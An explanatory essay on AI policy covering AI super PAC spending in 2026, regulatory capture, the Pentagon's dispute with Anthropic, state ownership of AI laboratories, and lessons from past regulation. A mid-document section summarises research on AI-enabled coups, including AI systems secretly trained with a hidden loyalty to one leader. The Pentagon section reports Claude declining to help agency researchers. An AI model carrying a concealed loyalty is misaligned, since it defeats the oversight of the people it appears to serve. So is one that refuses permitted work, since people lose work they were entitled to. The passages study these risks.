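Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of a venture capital firm, each gave $25 million to one network, Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic.

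The figures below come from Stan, from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Money raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
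| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Together the networks spent at least $117 million. Stan cites an independent tracker's lower figure of $79 million, which covers only House and Senate seats. Meta also announced $65 million for its own groups in state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

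AI companies spent heavily against each other in 2026, whereas in the simple version of Olson's theory the companies agree and the public stays quiet. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that the companies' two political networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the race of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. One of the networks, Leading the Future, had kept a particular critic out of Congress but had not replaced him with an opponent of regulation.

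The public also made its views known. By late October the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI was. Groups linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the state, which Trump had carried by 18 points.

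Money probably matters more in races that few people follow. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). That doesn't prove the advertisements caused his loss. Leading the Future's 41 wins are also weak evidence of its influence, because many were in safe seats.

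Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a network that wants fewer laws needs less loyalty from politicians than one that wants more, because, as NDTV Profit notes, a determined opponent can block or weaken legislation much more easily than supporters can pass it.

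### What experts think capture would look like

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes a good law that a company persuaded Congress to pass and a bad law that officials wrote without industry influence.

They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked what AI policy should achieve, what companies wanted from it and how companies tried to get it. At the time, none of the people they contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

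Most of the experts feared capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost $1 billion. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The experts worried more about companies influencing ideas than about companies giving money. In 15 interviews they named agenda-setting as an important kind of influence, as when a company persuades officials that any new rule would help China win. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and companies withholding or selecting information in nine. Only four experts called donations and gifts important, but the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future existed. Lobbying was already growing, and Wei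 and colleagues cite a count in which the number of AI lobbyists rose by 120% in 2023, with industry employing 85% of them.

Seventeen interviews can show how capture might happen, but not how often it does. A group without company employees may also be quicker to suspect companies.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar behaviour in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture, including disputed interpretations of privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest demands restraint. The authors say they don't measure how much capture occurs. The count also depends on what journalists choose to report, and some claims that regulation slows innovation are true.

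Both papers weaken the popular argument that AI should be left to markets because companies can influence regulators. Companies that can influence a regulator can also influence the decision not to have one. A legislature can legitimately reject a safety bill after weighing its costs, but if it rejects the bill because of a misleading industry briefing, it may be as captured as the airline board Stigler described.

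### Whether large companies want licences to keep out rivals

Critics who warn of regulatory capture in AI usually argue that the leading companies want licensing because it would shut out newcomers. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. If a licence cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, that would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million.

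Altman gave safety as his reason and said the rules shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source developers. A high threshold would largely prevent that. For a newcomer planning a $1 billion training run, a $20 million licence would add only 2% to the cost. Delay could be worse, because a start-up that waited six months for approval might run out of money while an established company relied on sales of its older models.

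The accusation that AI companies want licensing to protect their position fits their current proposals less well. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would not let government testers block a release, and Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval to block one. If licensing were an easy way to protect their position, the companies would have a strong reason to keep asking for it, but they may have concluded that an agency able to stop a start-up could also stop them.

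A former congressional staffer offered Wei and colleagues a more convincing explanation. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Such a law could still benefit the public if those practices are good. But the same companies might also use their influence to stop the standard from rising.

Groups other than AI companies might also try to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, health workers and many others. Lawyers might press a licensing agency to reject a model that gives excellent legal advice, both because they worry about errors and because they want to protect their fees. These groups would have much less to lobby about if the agency could consider only biological weapons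 and cyberattacks.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials can also misuse power over AI for their own purposes, even when no industry is influencing them. Critics think the Pentagon misused its power this way against Anthropic.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let him exclude its products from the department's contracts and from contractors' work on them.

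Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts and got opposite results, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explain:

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
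| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Hegseth retaliate against Anthropic's public statements? | Yes, which violated the Constitution | No, he responded to its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won 2–1 on 25 September |

The Washington court relied partly on two incidents. Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required a malicious motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according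 to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The government can reasonably argue that it should decide which lawful military operations go ahead, because voters choose the president, who answers for those operations, and nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also needs to know that software will work. But Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) point out in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that the government could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. The designation also affects contractors who were happy with Anthropic's terms. The department can reply that a refusal would be just as dangerous in a contractor's software, but the department kept using Claude after the designation, which makes the danger look less urgent.

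The dispute matters to the debate over state direction of AI because officials could use only purchasing laws against Anthropic. If they had also controlled licences, they could have delayed its next model until it accepted the contract. A company can survive losing a $200 million customer more easily than losing permission to sell at all.

### When the state is owner, customer and regulator

The federal government has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to Huddleston and DeHaven. If it took shares in AI laboratories, it would partly own companies that it also regulates and buys from.

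Suppose the government owns 5% of a laboratory worth $1 trillion, and a safety order would cut the company's value by 10%. The order would cost the public fund $5 billion. With the 50% stake that Bernie Sanders proposes, it would cost $50 billion. Officials might then hesitate to issue the order, or might buy the laboratory's products to protect the government's investment. A president could also pressure the company for political reasons and describe this as looking after the public's money.

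Governments already have a financial interest in AI companies because they tax their profits. If one company loses business to another, the government can collect the tax from the winner instead. But a government that owned shares in only one of them would have a financial reason to care which one wins.

Research on public ownership suggests the conflict is real. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned facilities in the United States broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. Governments owned those facilities outright, so a small non-voting stake could have a much weaker effect.

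### Whether a state project could help someone seize power

People who seize a country by force have always needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep working, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this protection by replacing the people who might refuse.

Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

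The leaders of a single state-controlled project would be more likely to have exclusive access to the best model, and secrecy would make it harder for Congress or the courts to learn how they used it. With several laboratories, people outside any one of them would have comparable AI and might detect a hidden loyalty in its model or help defend against an attack.

But the same argument applies to companies. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about executives, and a private laboratory with a long lead could give its chief executive exclusive access too. A president already commands soldiers and police, so fewer people could stop him, while an executive would face less routine supervision by elected officials. No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace a large number of people. The argument is a reason to avoid any single organisation, public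 or private, having an unmatched model.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved the related problem of when a military model should refuse orders. A model that refuses orders could endanger troops, but one that never refuses could help a president carry out an illegal order. A law could require military models to follow lawful orders and refuse clearly illegal ones, as soldiers must. Engineers would then have to build a model that can tell the difference, which is hard when even lawyers disagree about which orders are legal.

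### Private power and weak capture

People who favour state direction think public choice theory ignores the alternative, which is to leave these decisions to companies. Voters can remove a president who handles AI badly, but not the head of a laboratory. In November 2026 they changed control of Congress but had no vote on which models OpenAI or Google would train. Customers, employees and competitors restrain companies, but someone who doesn't use AI and loses a job to it has almost no influence over the company that made it.

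Private wealth can influence elections as well. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, spent more than $445 million on the 2026 election, according to NDTV Profit. That is nearly four times as much as the two AI networks spent combined. A small state has fewer powers for such a person to buy influence over, but also fewer with which to restrain him.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people diagnose capture too readily. An accuser should explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry intended and caused the change. Evidence that a company benefited from a rule isn't enough. Someone who blames capture for New York's decision to cut the RAISE Act's planned fines by 90% would need evidence that the public is worse off and that companies caused the cut, since legislators also wanted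 to match California's law.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation worse than having none, from weak capture, which reduces its benefits. Suppose a safety law would prevent $1 billion in expected damage a year at a cost of $100 million, but lobbyists weaken it until it prevents only $400 million at the same cost. The public loses $600 million of the benefit but still gains $300 million overall. Repealing the law because companies had influenced it would make the public worse off.

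### How well the safeguards work

Judicial review lets someone outside the government check whether officials had the power they used. It gave Anthropic some protection. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the California court issued its first order against one designation on 26 March, 23 days after Hegseth's decision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. That court issued its final ruling 206 days after Hegseth's decision.

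The wording of the law also limited what judges could do. The Washington court interpreted ambiguous parts of the statute in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. It also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before such an order, but called the error harmless. Congress could strengthen judicial review by defining the danger narrowly and stating that an order lapses if officials skip the required steps.

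An independent commission has several members with fixed terms, so a new president can't immediately replace them all. The best-known evidence for independence comes from central banks. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation. An AI commission would have no similar figure for how much catastrophic risk it had prevented.

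Legal independence may also fail in practice. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law lets a president remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The commission's chair now helps lead Trump's AI task force. Independence from a president also doesn't prevent capture by industry, since Stigler's airline board was itself an independent commission.

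Disclosure lets voters and employees see who is funding efforts to influence policy, and object. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. But donors can avoid disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a report that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Public First has received millions from donors whose names aren't public. Anthropic forbids the nonprofit it funds from using its money on elections, but that money can cover other expenses and free up other donations for campaigning.

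Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government and funding researchers who don't depend on companies, so officials can check what lobbyists tell them. These recommendations respond to the kinds of influence described by the experts they interviewed, though the interviews don't test whether the recommendations work.

Kalash proposes that the state hold its shares through a separate fund with limited votes. As further safeguards, any board members the fund appointed would have to be independent and concerned only with financial returns, and companies would get no immunity from lawsuits or competition law and would have to bid openly for government contracts. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad. An American fund couldn't copy that rule and still own part of OpenAI, so its independence would depend on limits that a later Congress could repeal.

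## What past regulation of risky technologies shows

Officials who regulate medicines, nuclear reactors, aircraft, websites and personal data have also had to act with limited foresight while companies lobbied them for favours. Economists have tried to measure the costs of their rules and, less often, the harm they prevented.

### Medicines and the two kinds of approval error

Until 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could keep a new drug off the market only if the company hadn't shown that it was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to decide. At Senate hearings that began in 1959, witnesses testified that companies were charging high prices for new drugs that didn't work as advertised. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but some American doctors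 had received it for experiments, and the alarm helped pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective. The amendments also gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed its deadline.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 drug amendments, he used a model based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. The model fitted the years up to 1962 well and predicted 41 new drugs a year after that, about 25 a year more than companies introduced, or roughly 200 over eight years.

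He then asked whether those 200 drugs were worth having. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have weakened as doctors learned the truth, and should have weakened less after the law. He concluded that the loss of useful drugs far outweighed the waste the law prevented, and put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports his estimate as $300 million to $400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death.

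These figures depend heavily on a forecast based on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and the forecast treats this drop as temporary. If the number would have stayed at 27 without the law, then the law prevented 11 new drugs a year instead of 25. A comparison with Britain also gives a smaller effect. The United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% implied by the forecast. Peltzman replied that British companies also sold to Americans, so the American law probably discouraged them too.

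The study had a hostile reception. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critical comment under the same title, and a 1977 essay carried by the Cato Institute calls the policy community's response to such evaluations "exceedingly chilly". One reason to doubt the study is that it leaves out drug safety. Another is that Congress was trying to solve a real problem. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although many of those were combinations of older drugs, not new chemicals.

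A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or by refusing one that does (a Type II error). When the FDA approves a bad drug, journalists can interview the victims. People who die for lack of a drug it refused usually never find out that the drug existed, so officials have more to fear from approving too many drugs than from approving too few.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strict the FDA should be if it cared equally about patients harmed when it approves bad drugs and patients harmed when it rejects good ones. The usual standard of evidence lets 2.5% of useless drugs pass a trial by luck. They found that the best rate for pancreatic cancer drugs would be between 23.9% and 27.8%.

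Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) show the calculation in an earlier paper with the same title. They measure harm per patient on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and the side effects of a useless drug score 0.07, so refusing a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a bad one. They also assume that half of the drugs in trials work. The best trial then has 1,027 patients in each group. For a trial of that size, their formulas imply these results if companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones:

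| Share of useless drugs that may pass | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (usual standard) | 2.5 | 19.1 | 2.5 × 0.07 + 19.1 × 0.71 = 13.7 |
| 27.86% (best for this disease) | 27.9 | 1.2 | 27.9 × 0.07 + 1.2 × 0.71 = 2.8 |

The looser standard does about a fifth as much harm as the usual one. A bigger trial could reduce refusals under the usual standard, but patients would wait longer for the result. For prostate cancer, which scores only 0.05 because treatments already exist, the same method gives a standard about twice as strict as the usual one.

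But as *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) points out, a looser standard might change which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) conservatively estimates that a final-stage trial costs $50 million. If a drug that the company knew to be useless had a 2.5% chance of passing a single trial, running the trial would be profitable only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. With a 27.86% chance, $179 million would be enough. Lawsuits, damage to its reputation and insurers' refusal to pay would deter the company somewhat. In the pancreatic cancer example, the usual standard is better if useless drugs outnumber effective ones by more than about seven to one.

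The FDA has become more flexible about trial methods. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's 2026 draft guidance covers trials that borrow outside evidence, but the agency expects companies to do more work in advance to show that the design is sound.

An agency that licensed AI models would face the same two errors. It might approve a model that helps a terrorist, or block one that would have found thousands of software flaws before criminals did. Weighing these errors would be much harder for AI because nobody has data on the harm from a catastrophic model. Suppose wrongly blocking a safe model costs $1 billion. If wrongly approving a dangerous one costs $100 billion, the agency should block any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it costs $10 trillion, the threshold falls to about 0.01%,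 and the agency might have to block nearly everything. The harm could also reach people who had never used AI, such as those killed by a virus made with a model's help, whereas a drug's side effects fall mainly on patients who hope to benefit from it.

### Nuclear power and rules that changed during construction

American reactors needed a federal licence, and regulators could impose new safety requirements during construction. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a count showing that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work.

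Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Other countries had much milder increases, and South Korea's costs, in 2010 dollars, fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for two begun in 1997. The paper concludes that nuclear power doesn't inevitably become more expensive.

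Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) reject that conclusion in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They say costs rose in almost every country from the 1970s onwards, and that South Korea's figures came from its own nuclear utility without an independent audit. In the United States, 40% of reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't explain the industry's whole decline.

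They also object that the costs exclude interest on money borrowed during construction. At 8% a year, interest adds about 17% to the cost of a reactor built over five years but 51% to one built over eleven. Including it would raise the increase from 2.8-fold to about 3.6-fold. This objection weakens the claim that nuclear costs can stay under control, but it makes delay look even more expensive.

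Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the original paper, argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that regulation also caused much of the earlier increase. A 1971 court ruling forced officials to consider reactors' environmental effects more fully, and they stopped licensing for two years while they rewrote the rules. Reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The timing supports him, but he acknowledges that wages and material prices were also rising in the 1970s.

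*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used detailed accounts to trace 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The Institute for Progress takes this as evidence that regulation made reactors expensive. Inspections and redesigns created work for engineers and supervisors, but so did poor management, and the 72% figure doesn't separate the two sources of work.

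For a more direct estimate, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to inspectors and safety procedures interfering with construction. Workers also became much less productive. In one survey of six plants, workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on shortages of tools and materials, which have little to do with safety rules.

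The 30% is probably too low as an estimate of all safety spending. For example, a newer design cools itself with less help from operators in an emergency but needs a steel shell five times as thick, and the study counts that change as research and development, not safety. But the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of a plant's total costs in 1976 and 1987, so it may not be representative of the rest of the plant. The evidence shows that safety rules, especially changes to them during construction, caused a substantial part of the American cost increase, but not that they caused most of it.

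The public benefit of strict nuclear safety rules depends on what produces the electricity when reactors aren't built. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Our World in Data) estimates that nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. Gas causes 2.8 and coal 24.6, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause nearly 200 more deaths a year. Modern coal plants with good filters would do less damage, and nuclear power might have killed more people under weaker rules. But a rule that makes a reactor slightly safer can still increase total deaths if it leads a utility to burn coal instead.

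The construction problem is smaller for AI developers because a company can train a model in months, while a reactor takes years to build. A new rule can usually apply to the next model without much delay. Pielke wants regulators to show a substantial hazard before they change the requirements for a half-built reactor, and a similar limit could protect training runs already under way. The comparison with coal also applies to AI, since customers may switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards if regulators delay a well-protected American one.

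### Aircraft safety and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft's design before passengers can fly in it. It also licenses pilots and oversees maintenance. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes the causes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA and, in most cases, avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

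In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack each time a passenger boards an airliner. It fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. No comparable set of countries did without safety regulation, so the study can't show how much of the decline was due to regulation. Better engines and navigation also helped, and airlines had their own reasons to be careful because a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens away customers.

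The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. This arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its new MCAS system could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings contributed to two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

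The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure the responsible FAA officials understood the change. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave the system out of pilots' manuals. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work said they had seen potential undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China and many other countries had done so.

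The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees throughout the decades in which flying became safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. The danger was that a company could change a critical system while officials kept evaluating the earlier version. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

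Plans for private AI auditors would need similar protection. An auditor who examines a model in March may know little about the version sold in June after further training. A company can also connect the same model to new tools that let it do much more. Requiring companies to report such changes would address this, but the auditor would still need enough expertise to see which ones mattered.

### Ending control of fares while keeping control of safety

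Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. An airline needed permission to offer a cheaper flight on a new route, and rivals could object. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out these controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power over safety.

Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston's *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986) estimated what fares and schedules would have been in 1977 if airlines had been free to set them. Travellers would have gained about $6 billion a year from lower fares and more frequent flights. The estimate depends on how well the study reconstructed a market that didn't exist in 1977. After deregulation, some small towns needed subsidies to keep their flights, and mergers later left four airlines with most of the domestic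 market.

Critics of the reform feared, with some reason, that competing airlines would save money on maintenance. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Yet the worldwide risk in Barnett and Reig Torra's figures fell by more than half in the decade after 1978, and American flying also kept getting safer.

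Airline deregulation is the closest precedent for the choice between state direction and targeted rules. Airlines became free to decide what to sell, but an agency kept the power to ground them. This suggests that the government can stop a dangerous product without deciding what companies should make, and that fierce price competition is compatible with high safety standards if an inspector enforces them.

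The split would be less clear for AI. An official can check an aircraft's brakes without considering its route, because the route has little effect on the danger. With frontier models, the ability a company wants to sell may itself be the danger. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both a bank's security team and a thief, so a safety agency that restricts this ability also restricts what the company can build. An agency could limit its influence by regulating only a few such abilities.

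### The internet

People who want AI companies to lead often point to the early internet. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post and lets them remove offensive material without losing that protection. In July 1997 the Clinton administration's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business, and that any necessary rules should be predictable, minimal and simple.

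American online retail sales grew from about $28 billion in 2000 to more than $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to the Census Bureau, and most of the world's largest internet companies are American. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), Anupam Chander argues that American companies succeeded partly because liability and privacy rules were stricter in Europe and Asia. This is plausible, but the whole country got the same rules at about the same time, so nobody can compare American states with and without them. The United States also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language. And from 2000, European law gave websites some protection too, as long as they removed illegal material once they knew about it.

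The harms of social media are just as hard to measure. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about 22% as much as it typically does when someone loses a job. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and his co-authors paid a random group of adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those people became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news.

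Other researchers found very little harm. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019) used surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. An average could hide serious harm to a minority, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. The college study avoids the second problem, but it covers Facebook in 2005, which had no algorithm recommending short videos to twelve-year-olds.

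For AI, the most useful part of this history may be how long good evidence took to arrive. Researchers published the first convincing experiments more than a decade after Facebook opened. By then, billions of people used social media and companies had built their businesses around it. The companies held the best data and had no general duty to share it. Disclosure rules would have let researchers start earlier without preventing new sites from launching.

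Section 230 is also an awkward model for AI rules that rely on liability, because it blocks lawsuits that people could otherwise bring. Its protection covers material that someone else provides. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer may not qualify unless Congress extends that protection to AI companies.

### Privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Companies need a legal reason, such as consent, to use personal data, and people can ask a company to show them or delete the data it holds about them. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

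Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they report that after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them did little immediate damage. The researchers worry more about the fall in new apps, because nobody can tell in advance which will become popular. Their model suggests that this fall would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

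The study's main weakness is that it had no unaffected group to compare with, because developers around the world sell in the same store. Google was also removing low-quality apps and changing its rules during those years. The researchers tried to separate the effects of these changes from GDPR's, but they couldn't observe a European app market without GDPR.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It found that the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and that the average deal was 39.6% smaller. These figures cover only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would enforce the law. Others may have moved their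 money to the United States, which would make the gap larger than Europe's own loss.

Neither study puts a value on privacy. If an app closed because it could no longer sell its users' locations without asking, the app study counts the lost app but not the end of the tracking. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, found that the number of people a data company could observe on European travel websites fell by about 12.5% after the law took effect. This is evidence that some people wanted the protection and used their new rights, but it doesn't show whether those rights were worth as much as the missing apps.

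A frontier AI law would probably affect start-ups much less than GDPR did. GDPR applies to a two-person app business as well as to Google, while the American state laws on frontier AI put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A law that regulated everyone who used AI to screen job applicants or approve loans would be more like GDPR, so the app study would be more relevant to it.

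### Conditions that went with success

Regulators did best when they could measure the harm, when each product stayed much the same after approval, and when small accidents gave them a chance to learn before a big one. Here is how the five cases and frontier AI compare:

| | Can people measure the harm? | Does the product stay the same? | Do small accidents come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Usually, in trials | Yes | Often, as side effects in trials |
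| Nuclear power | Poorly, because serious accidents are so rare | Builders had to change designs during construction | Some equipment failures, but few accidents |
| Aviation | Yes | Mostly, for decades | Yes, many |
| Internet | Slowly, and researchers still disagree | No | Yes, but few companies had to report them |
| Privacy | Data leaks, yes; loss of privacy, barely | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Break-ins, yes; the risk of catastrophe, barely | No, companies update and replace models within months | For hacking, yes; for biological weapons, perhaps not |

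Aviation fits all three conditions best and has the most impressive safety record. But five cases are too few to prove that the conditions caused the success. Airlines also had an unusually strong interest in safety, because their own customers and crews died in crashes. Nuclear regulation looks like a success or a failure depending on whether one counts accidents or unbuilt power stations.

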